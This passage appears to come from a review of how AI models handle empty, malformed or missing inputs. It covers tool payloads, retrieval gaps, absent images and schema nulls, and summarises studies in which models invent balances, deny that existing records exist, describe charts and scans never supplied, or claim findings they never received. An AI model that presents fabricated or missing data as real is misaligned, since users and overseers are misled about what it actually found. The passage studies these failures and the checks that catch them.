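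To catch such replies, Singh proposes a detector that flags a reply if the payload was empty or malformed and the reply contains a term from a list that includes "privacy", "restricted" and "not authorized". On the 396 replies to the neutral prompt, it raised no false alarms but missed the one unfaithful refusal, which cited the limits of the model's functions. Any such list will miss wordings that its author didn't think of. The status line avoids this problem because it has only two permitted forms, but the detector checks the payload itself and so doesn't depend on what the model reports. A designer could use both, running the detector on the text below a FAILED line to catch false explanations.

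### When "no records found" is a fabrication

Singh's study found a fabrication rate of 56.6% under its neutral prompt, while Sethi and colleagues found 8.43% under theirs. Older models probably account for some of the difference, since Singh tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models. The payloads also differ. But much of the difference may come from how the studies treated one kind of reply.

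Singh's instructions to the judge count "no transactions found" as a fabrication if the model presents it as a real result. One reply classed as a fabrication was "It seems that there is no profile data available for user ID usr_4821." A very similar reply to the same kind of payload said the model had been unable to retrieve the profile, and the judge counted it as honest. Singh's three categories group replies like the first with invented figures, although the paper describes the typical fabrication as treating an empty or malformed payload as a genuine "no data" result.

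The 56.6% represents 224 of 396 replies. If half of those 224 only stated that nothing was found, counting them as honest would lower the rate to 28.3%. If three quarters did, the rate would be 14.1%, and at about 85% it would match the 8.43% from Sethi and colleagues. The true share is unknown, so the two studies may disagree a great deal or hardly at all.

Like Singh, Sethi and colleagues call it a fabrication to read missing data as "none". But their questions ask for one exact value, to which "none" is rarely a natural answer, while about ten of Singh's 30 requests ask for things like transactions, past orders or audit events, of which there may really be none. An account with no transactions would produce the same empty list as Singh's payload, and under the closed-world assumption "no transactions found" is the correct reading of it. "The search returned no transactions" is safe whether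 or not the account has any, because it describes the payload and makes no claim about the account.

The case for calling such replies fabrications is stronger when the records are known to exist. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found such cases in commercial services in *SilentProbe*. They sent four queries to a service for finding people by job and employer, and each query returned a success code with no error.

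| Seniority | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | not specified | 160,884 |

The service accepts "vp" but not "vice_president", for which it returned zero records instead of an error. It also requires a comma in the size range. When the range had a hyphen, the service ignored the filter, which is why the last two counts are identical. The hyphen mistake is harder to notice because 160,884 records look like a good result.

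Li and colleagues then had twelve models answer questions such as how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. The models used a different people-search service, which didn't recognise the obvious search terms, so it returned zero rows for many queries. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended this way, the models told the user that there were no such people, and in 28% they did so without hedging. One reply was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In a further 12%, the models invented a figure. They retried with another term in 11 of the 94 runs and never found one that worked. One model dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 records, most of them irrelevant.

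Unlike Sethi and colleagues, Li and colleagues included control queries that the service understood and that returned real rows. The models didn't claim that records were missing in those cases, so the false statements were a response to the empty result rather than a general tendency. Most replies to an empty result did contain a hedge, which is better than a flat denial but leaves the user to find out whether the records exist, with less information than the model had.

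### Data that is only partly missing

A careful reader might at least be suspicious of an empty list. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for subtler losses in ToolUniverse, a collection that connects AI agents to scientific databases. (This is Devansh Singh; Aarushi Singh wrote the study of refusals.) The agent sends a request to a wrapper, a small program that translates it for the database's API, the interface that programs use to query the database. Each stage can drop information as the result returns to the agent.

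The audit confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 databases and related tools. The API was at fault in 52 of them and the wrapper in 25. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants, records which laboratories' submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. Its API returns this information, but the wrapper leaves it out, so an agent can't tell which submissions count. In BiGG, a database of metabolic models, the API returns null for one model's organism, even though the organism appears elsewhere on the website. An agent could read that response correctly and still be wrong to report that the database doesn't list the organism.

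The audit doesn't show how common these failures are. An AI agent first read the documentation to find likely faults, and Singh and colleagues then checked 198 test cases by hand, so the 91 come from places where they already expected faults. The audit does show that tools scientists use have failures like those in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark. The agent in the audit generally disclosed errors such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that a result might have been cut short.

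Kaynar and colleagues measured the effect of partial data. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one tool call in each run go wrong. In one task, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. An agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the correct figure was 48,750. Across all four agents, 38.3% of runs with partial results led to fabrication, a higher rate than for any other fault. DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial results.

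Sethi and colleagues also tested a truncated payload, but it produced a dishonest reply in only 3.5% of cases under the deployment prompt. Their response was cut off before the requested value, so the gap was obvious, whereas a model can add up half a sales table without noticing that anything is missing. Partial results like this are probably the hardest case for a status line, since a model can only write FAILED if it recognises the failure. An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues is consistent with this. When they instructed agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, the fabrication rate after permission errors fell from 15% to 6%, while the rate after partial results went from 38% to 40%.

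Their results also qualify the finding that models are honest about signalled failures. The agents fabricated in 14.7% of runs after a timeout, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash never did under the deployment prompt in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark. The difference is probably due to the tasks. In Sethi and colleagues' benchmark, the model has one tool and one value to find, so an error leaves it with no data to use. An agent with eight tools and several steps can continue after an error and build an answer from whatever else it has collected.

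### Turning silent failures into errors

If models handle errors better than bad data, one solution is to convert the bad data into errors before the model sees it. Sethi and colleagues suggest this for future work. Without relying on the model, a few lines of ordinary code in the wrapper could check whether a balance is a number and, if it isn't (for example, if it is null, "[REDACTED]" or "#Zx!!"), replace the whole payload with an error.

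Kaynar and colleagues came close to testing this idea in an experiment that kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. With misleading partial data, the agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs. With an explicit notice that the data was unavailable, they fabricated in 16.0%, and the share of correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%. With a valid but empty result, they fabricated in 19.8%. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly benefited.

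An error can also stop a bad query before it runs. In Li and colleagues' study, twelve models queried a service that accepts 18 department names, but its description gives only one as an example. The models guessed wrong in all 88 attempts. When Li and colleagues listed the accepted names in the schema, the machine-readable description of the tool's inputs, none of 89 attempts failed. The list helps the model choose a valid name and lets software reject an invalid one with an error message that gives the valid names.

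The same pattern held across 27 companies' services. When a schema stated the rule for an input in machine-readable form, all 111 bad values produced errors. When only the prose description stated the rule, 44 of 61 bad values failed silently. Li and colleagues reached these services through Monid, a company they are affiliated with, and Monid's software raised 110 of the 111 errors. An agent that contacts a service directly may not have such software in between, and a good schema would then protect the agent only to the extent that the model reads the schema or the service enforces it.

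Neither kind of check would have caught the half-read sales table, because every row was valid. To catch it, the tool has to report how many rows exist as well as how many it returned. A program can then compare the two numbers and mark the result as incomplete before anyone adds up the sales.

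## Document search that does not find the answer

A database can count its matching rows, but a document search usually can't show a program that something is missing. It ranks passages by how well they match a question and returns the best few, even if none contains the answer.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts the results of such a search into a language model's input. Software first splits the documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, the search returns a fixed number of passages, often three to five, and the model is usually instructed to answer only from them.

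Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, use the example "When was Parasite's director born?" Answering it requires two passages, one that names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director and one that gives his birth year. The answer can go missing at four points.

| Where the answer goes missing | What the model might receive | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't in the collection | Passages about the film's awards | Adding documents |
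| The search doesn't retrieve it | Passages about the film's awards | Searching again in other words |
| The search retrieves only part of it | The director's name but no birth year | Searching for the missing part |
| A retrieved passage is wrong | A false birth year | Checking another source |

The model's input can be the same in the first two cases. The model can correctly report that the answer isn't in the passages it received, but it can't determine from them whether the answer is elsewhere in the collection.

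### Labelling the passages separately from the reply

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the passages may have lacked the information or the model may have misused it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, separated these causes by labelling the passages independently of the reply. Passages are sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the two sufficient together. Applying this label doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so sufficient passages can still be wrong.

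People labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of their labels. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label larger sets of questions. Adding passages made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

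Models also answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient passages, because they had memorized the answer, filled a gap from memory or guessed. A system that always abstained in these cases would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2–10%.

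Later work suggests that an instruction to abstain isn't enough. Chen and Hua's team told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and some declined to answer more than a quarter of the questions with sufficient passages. Chen and colleagues built a small scorer that judges the passages before the model writes anything. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model. A program can check the model's reply against the scorer's judgment, although the scorer gets about one pair in six wrong.

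A two-value label also hides partial answers. *CLADE* (2026) points out that "insufficient" includes passages that narrow the answer without settling it. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, studied another kind of partial answer, using three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. A student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score it requires and whether a 70% average is enough.

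Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts of questions that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. These rates fell to 0% and 6% when one added sentence told the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it didn't cover. The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into "no". A single status for the whole reply would be wrong for at least one part of a partly answered question, so each part needs its own status.

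### Searching for answers that do not exist

Some questions have no answer in any document. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and compared their replies with and without a search tool. Some unanswerable questions were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

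Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the abstention rate on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them improved slightly, so the harm from having a search tool is small for most models. More searching may increase the harm. When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19, its abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

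A likely reason is that few documents state that a question has no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained on 89–99% of questions when all the retrieved documents gave such a sign, but on only 16–20% when all of them seemed to support an answer. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole difference.

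Xie and colleagues also tried adding documents that stated the questions were unanswerable, but this raised abstention by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search ranked those documents too low. Putting examples of good abstentions in the prompt raised the abstention rate more, from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points.

### A decision field that is well formed but wrong

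In the experiments so far, someone has to read the reply to find out whether the model abstained. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, made abstention a separate output state. Every reply is a JSON object with four fields: a decision (either "answer" or "abstain"), the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. Software restricts the model's output to this format.

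Setiawan drew 500 questions from Natural Questions, which mostly ask for a single fact, and 500 from HotpotQA, which combine facts from two passages. Each question came with five passages, in up to four versions:

- **Supportive:** all five slots hold passages with the evidence, repeated to fill the space.
- **Degraded:** three slots hold such passages, and two hold passages on the topic that lack the answer.
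- **Missing:** all five passages are on the topic but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supports a false answer, and the other four lack the answer.

To make a misleading passage, Setiawan's software replaced the correct answer with a similar one. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". Only 532 of the 1,000 questions allowed a clean replacement. Three small models were told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. The table gives the share of questions each model answered, and they abstained on the rest.

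| Model | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 60% | 59% | under 1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 91% | under 1% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 87% | 0% | 45% |

The figures are averages across the two question sets, and the last two columns cover only the 532 questions with a misleading version. The decision field was almost perfect when the answer was missing, although Phi-4-mini also abstained on about 40% of the questions it had good evidence for. When a passage was misleading, the models answered 41.6% of questions on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

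When given misleading passages, the models answered much more often on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA. Llama's rates were 74.3% and 27.9%. Setiawan suggests that a false name in HotpotQA often breaks the chain of facts, which makes the error easier to detect. Another reason may be that HotpotQA questions need two passages and the misleading version supplies only the edited one, so the evidence is incomplete as well as false.

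The format guarantees that the field contains one of two words, but the word can still be wrong. The models were instructed to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. A misleading passage does contain enough to give an answer, and it can even count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. In that case, "answer" was the correct decision under the instruction, but Setiawan counts it as an error because the passage was false.

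The models also usually had no way to detect the falsehood. They answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without any passages, and the other four passages didn't contain the true answer. A person with only those five passages would probably name Anne Archer too. The experiment therefore shows the limits of the decision field more than a failure of the models to follow instructions.

Asking the models to reason step by step before deciding barely helped, reducing the share of misleading questions they answered to 37.8%. Setiawan also had each model answer from memory and abstain if it was confident in a different answer. This cut the share to 13.3%, but the models then abstained on about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from supportive passages. The models' memories were too poor to be a good check on the documents. Comparing independent documents might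 work better, but Setiawan leaves that to future work.

### "Not in these documents" and "not known"

In Setiawan's test, abstaining is the only correct response when the passages lack the answer, even if the model knows it. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows a possible drawback of this rule. The study is mainly about attackers who tamper with retrieved passages, but in one control test, Llama 3.1 8B received three true passages on unrelated topics. The system prompt told it to answer only from the passages and to say "Not enough information" if they were insufficient.

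The model abstained in all 147 runs. When given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, it answered the same questions correctly 83.7% of the time. With the passages that the search found, its accuracy was lower, at 77.6%. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it replied "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. The runs covered only 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects, so the model's memory would probably be less useful on other questions.

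In all 147 abstentions, the system was right that the passages did not contain the answer. However, a user who took an abstention to mean "the system doesn't know" would usually have been misled. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) separates missing evidence from missing knowledge by testing whether the retrieved passages contain the answer and whether the model can answer without them.

| | The passages contain the answer | The passages lack the answer |
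|---|---|---|
| **The model knows it** | Both sources can supply it | Not in these documents, but known |
| **The model doesn't know it** | Only the passages can supply it | Not known |

Whether an abstention in the top right cell is a loss depends on what the user needs. If a customer asks about a shop's refund policy, abstaining is correct because the shop's documents are the authority, and a remembered policy could be out of date or belong to another shop. If a user just wants to know which team Kaepernick is on, abstaining withholds a correct answer for no benefit.

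Answering from memory is riskier when the questions are harder. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested models on 557 questions with a Wikipedia search tool from which they had removed the passages containing the answers. The tool returned a message that began "NULL_RESULT" and said it had found nothing reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on only 3.2% of the questions. They answered about 39% correctly from memory and about 43% wrongly, although the strict scoring overstates the errors. In a test with the ordinary search tool, even telling the models to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence raised their abstention rate only to 17.3%.

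Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded very differently to the same message. Their abstention rate rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. An empty list worked about as well as the bare word "NULL_RESULT", at just over 79% abstention, while a warning above the usual irrelevant passages produced 29.2%. Designers therefore can't assume that a null from the search tool will have the same effect on every model.

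The null was also always true in this test, because the researchers knew which answers they had removed. A search tool in real use has to predict whether it has failed, whereas a service can directly detect that its request timed out. One detector, set to wrongly reject about 5% of answerable questions, caught only 16% of the unanswerable ones in one question set and 37% in the other. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the detector is the weak point for models that obey the null.

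A clearer output would have one field for whether the passages support an answer and another for the answer's source. The Kaepernick reply could then give the 49ers as the answer and mark it as coming from memory, and the receiving program could decide whether to accept it. The reason for an abstention can also come from outside the model. In *PassiveQA* (2026), ordinary code determines whether the collection lacks the topic or covers it without the needed information, and the model then writes a refusal based on that reason.

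The program should also record which component made the decision. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that the verdict "insufficient evidence" can come from a model that abstained or from a rule that overrode the model's answer.

### Testing whether an answer depends on the passages

A model's account of where its answer came from can be false. Chandradevan and colleagues also tested Search-R1, a model trained to use search. It almost never abstained when the tool returned the null result, and in 72% of its wrong replies, its reasoning described a finding it had never received.

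In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's answer comes from the passages it is given or from memory. Software replaces each name in the question and passages with an invented name of the same type, so that Gareth Bale becomes Elian Voss throughout. The model answers the renamed question, and the software changes any invented names in its answer back to the originals. The result should match the model's original answer if the passages determine the answer, but probably won't if the original answer came from memory, because the model has no memorized facts about Elian Voss.

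The software does this with three sets of invented names and calculates a score:

score = renamed versions with a matching answer / all renamed versions

The system abstains if the score is below 0.60, so at least two of the three answers must match. In one example, the question is which position Bale played in his final season, but the passage says only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model originally answers "winger". It gives the same answer for one renamed version and reports no information for the other two, so the score is 0.33 and the system abstains.

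GPT-5.1's answers matched 80.4% of the time when the passages supported the answer and 21.5% of the time when the passages only mentioned the relevant names. When the software used other real names, the gap was much smaller (68.7% against 47.5%), probably because the model has also learned about those names.

On 200 difficult unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained 71% of the time, compared with 11% for a method based on Sufficient Context. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose questions on which that method favoured answering, so it was bound to do badly in this comparison. On FaithEval, another set of unanswerable questions, the two methods abstained about equally often with GPT-5.1, at 70.1% and 70.7%. Twin Worlds did better on MIRAGE, a set of answerable questions, where it abstained on only 0.5% and the other method abstained on 49.6%.

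The test requires three extra answers from the model for each question, and it works better for questions about named people, places and organisations than for questions about mathematics or procedures. It also can't detect a false passage. If a passage names Anne Archer as the singer, the renamed passage will name an invented singer, and the model's answers will match. Nguyen and colleagues' method could therefore accept the false answer "Anne Archer" because it comes from the passage, and withhold the true answer "San Francisco 49ers" because it comes from memory.

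## Questions about an image that was never supplied

A user might ask "What is the highest value in this chart?" and forget to attach the chart, or the upload might fail. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) should reply that there is no chart, but models often describe one anyway. Software can detect the missing image before the request reaches the model by counting the attachments, which is easier than judging whether passages of text contain an answer.

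### OpenAI's missing-image test

CharXiv is a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. For GPT-5's system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv and found that 87% of o3's replies were deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. GPT-5's training had rewarded it for admitting failure, including on requests with important content deleted, so the test was similar to its training. On AbstentionBench, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, only slightly more than o3's 44%.

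Later models did worse on questions about missing charts. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, separates prompts with strict output formats from more lenient prompts.

| Model | Single overall rate | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 88.8% | 54% |

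The August test measured deceptive replies, while the December test measured whether the model attempted an answer, so part of the rise from 9% to 34% may come from the change in scoring. That change does not explain the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

OpenAI partly attributes answers about missing images to instructions such as "Only output an integer". That format leaves no way to report a missing chart, so the model has to break the format or invent a number. The format can't be the whole cause, because GPT-5.2 also answered 54% of the time under lenient formats, and GPT-5.1 did equally well under both. Strict formats seem to do harm when a model prioritizes following them over abstaining.

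In the same tests, the rate of deception with broken browsing tools stayed at about 9%, and in real traffic it fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A model can therefore improve in other respects while inventing more charts, which makes later system cards hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimate deception on typical ChatGPT prompts, and the deception tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover coding and an unavailable search tool. GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the missing search tool in 1.6% of replies at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result doesn't establish whether GPT-6 Astra is as honest about a missing image.

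### The mirage effect

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour the mirage effect. A model describes visual input that doesn't exist, without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging that it is making an assumption. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a valid task, such as an extra object in a real photograph. In a mirage, the task itself has a false premise, because there is no photograph.

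Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a benchmark of questions about images with the images removed. It covers 20 categories across medicine, science, technical subjects and everyday scenes. They tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Given only the question, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of the kind that evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90–100% of the time. Newer versions of a model sometimes did so more often than older ones.

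These rates are far above the 9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. Phantom-0 covers many subjects besides charts, and its questions are less likely to resemble OpenAI's training tasks. The two tests also score replies differently, so they don't show which figure is closer to GPT-5's behaviour in ordinary use.

Gemini 3 Pro sometimes diagnosed diseases from medical images it had never received. Asadi and colleagues asked it to describe and diagnose five kinds of image without supplying them: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI scan, a heart trace, a pathology slide and a photograph of skin. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

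The study uses one category, "No diagnosis found", for replies that mention the missing image, refusals on safety grounds, and empty replies. The patient would learn only from the first kind that the photograph needs to be uploaded again.

### High scores without images

An invented description can still lead to a correct answer, so accuracy doesn't expose the problem. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated a mirage score:

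mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

A model that gets 60% right with images and 45% right without them has a mirage score of 75%. The four models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. For every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

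Part of this is luck, because several of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions will get about half right. The mirage score doesn't subtract these lucky guesses, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean the text reveals three quarters of the answers.

The results of a second experiment are harder to attribute to luck. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark on chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of what the X-rays showed. Because the model had no access to the X-rays, the questions and answer options must contain patterns that reveal the answers. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore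 weak evidence that a model can interpret a scan.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by removing it and telling a model to guess. This probably misses some of them, because GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that there was no image and asked to guess than when it received the same questions without being told the image was missing. The models' explanations don't help either, because a description of an imagined X-ray looks the same as a description of a real one.

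### Why training doesn't teach models to notice

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the standard training objective. In each training example, the model receives an image and a question and has to predict the answer. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer, and training reduces the average loss.

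The lowest possible average loss for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the image are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). The difference is the information that the image adds to the question:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

A model gains less from using an image when the answer is easier to predict without it. Suppose the correct answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" in 95% of the training examples, and the X-ray always shows the answer. A model that reads X-rays perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores the X-ray and always gives "no" a probability of 95% has an average loss of only 0.29 bits. If the answers were evenly split, the lowest average loss a model could reach without the X-ray would be one bit.

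This can't be the full explanation. Across the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues studied, images raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. At the top of that range, a model that ignores the images will get far more questions wrong.

The other half of the argument applies in every area. Ordinary training data contain no examples with an absent or mismatched image, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does in those cases, and training doesn't correct it. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model behaves as if it had the most likely image for the question. Images often enter collections because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why the imagined scans show so much disease. They assume this last step without proving it, but it fits the medical results well.

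### Training with blank and wrong images

Their remedy, called TIDE, adds the missing examples. In its first stage, the model learns to match a question with the correct image among several candidates. The second stage presents each training question in four ways:

- with the correct image, where the model should answer
- with an all-black image, where it should say that the image is blank
- with a wrong image from the same subject area, such as another patient's X-ray
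- with a wrong image from a different area, such as a street scene

For the last two, the correct response is that the image doesn't show what the question is about. The two kinds of refusal are therefore worded differently, but both are still prose.

Ahmed and colleagues used TIDE to train 15 versions of ten open models, repeating some models with different random seeds. On 1,000 new questions, the original models answered as if the evidence were valid for 45.0–88.2% of the blank and wrong images. After training, the range was 2.9–18.1%. The models no longer made this mistake with blank images, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images from the same area. People find those difficult too, with two annotators disagreeing on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

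The effect carried over to MMStar, a benchmark the models hadn't trained on, where the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed within one point. Training on generic refusals didn't produce the improvement, so it seems to come from the blank and wrong images. It is less clear how much the first stage contributed, because the comparison across models doesn't include one trained on the second stage alone.

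One model raised false alarms, declining to answer on 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images across four training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Even at 3.5%, most refusals would be mistaken in a service where only one image in 100 is unusable. A developer would have to measure the false alarm rate of each trained version before using it.

### Signs of a mirage inside the model

A model might also ignore an image it was given. Asadi and colleagues suggest testing for this by comparing the model's replies with and without the image. If the replies don't change, the model isn't using the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to label individual replies. They labelled a reply to a question with an image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if its reply without the image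 was that it couldn't answer.

They then looked for questions that received both labels when slightly reworded. The image was present throughout. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish the two kinds of reply using the model's internal activity. A basic probe was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for the larger Qwen3 model, where guessing would give 50%. Probes based on the difference between matched replies reached 91.8% and 77.4%. A program handling a single request has no matched reply to compare, so the lower figures better indicate how well such a detector would work in practice.

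The labels are also only a proxy for whether a model used the image. A model that describes a normal chest X-ray when given no image may give the same answer after correctly reading a normal one, and the label will then wrongly indicate that it didn't use the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes, with the model sometimes answering from patterns in the text and sometimes from something like a false image it forms internally. Removing predictable questions from the training data might help with the first cause but probably not the second. The signal was strongest on radiology questions with little text to guess from, which is consistent with their proposal, but they haven't yet tested it by intervening in the models.

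### Checking the image before the model runs

A check in the surrounding software is much simpler. If a hospital's system requires a scan with every request, a few lines of code can count the attachments and return "image missing" without calling the model. The count is reliable and takes almost no computation. It would have caught every question in Phantom-0 and in OpenAI's test. It also avoids the conflict over "Only output an integer", because the model never has to reply.

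In an open conversation, the software first has to determine whether a question needs an image. "Is this a fracture?" needs one, though the user may have attached it several messages earlier. "What does a fracture look like on an X-ray?" can be answered without one, but a rule that looks for words like "X-ray" would wrongly flag it. A chat service may therefore need to have a model make this decision and tell the model how many images it has received.

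Counting attachments would also miss every blank or wrong image in Ahmed and colleagues' test, since each one is an attachment. Other checks can catch some of these images.

| Problem | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted file | Try to open it | Files that open but are partly damaged |
| Blank image | Measure how much the pixels vary | An empty page with a logo or border |
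| Wrong patient or document | Compare the identifier stored with the image to the one in the request | Images with a missing or wrong identifier |
| Old screenshot | Compare its time with the time of the request | A recent screenshot of the wrong window |
| Detail outside the picture | None that is simple | A car photographed without its number plate |

Checking an identifier can show that an X-ray belongs to another patient, even if the two patients' X-rays look alike. TIDE's models still make most of their mistakes on these look-alikes. The system has to depend on the model to tell whether a number plate is in the picture, because no identifier shows that. It therefore makes sense to run the simple checks first and train the model for the cases they can't catch.

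## Null values, refusal fields and stop reasons in model interfaces

A model can disobey an instruction such as "Only output an integer", but software can make any other output impossible.

A program usually sends a prompt to a model through an API and receives a response that contains content and metadata. The content is either ordinary text or JSON that follows a schema, which lists the expected fields and their types. The metadata includes a code for why the model stopped writing. A missing answer could therefore appear as a sentence in the text, a null in the JSON or a code in the metadata.

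### How a schema can force an answer

If a prompt merely asks for JSON, the model may reply with something else. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by masking out invalid tokens, as *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) puts it. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, explain that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it. It works as follows:

1. Before the model starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar, which determines the tokens that may come next at each point in the output.
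2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 100% again.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the output and returns to step 2.

Suppose a bank's service has timed out and the model has to fill in a balance. Without a constraint, it would have a 90% chance of beginning an apology, an 8% chance of writing a digit and a 2% chance of writing null.

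| Next token | No constraint | Number only | Number or null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of an apology | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| A digit | 8% | 100% | 80% |
| null | 2% | 0% | 20% |

If the schema allows only a number, the software divides 8 by 8, and the program always receives an invented balance. If the schema also allows null, the software divides 8 and 2 by 10, which gives the number 80% and null 20%. Null is the closest permitted equivalent of the apology, but the calculation doesn't take the meaning of the tokens into account. Many programs always pick the most probable token, so they would never return null here.

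A prompt can change this by telling the model to write null when the balance is unavailable. The model may then move most of the 90% to null before the software applies the mask. OpenAI suggests a similar instruction in *Structured Outputs*, the guide to its version of constrained decoding: tell the model to return empty values when the input doesn't suit the task. It warns that following the schema "can result in hallucinations" when the input is unrelated to it. A designer therefore has to permit null in the schema and tell the model when to use it.

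### Whether models use the null they are offered

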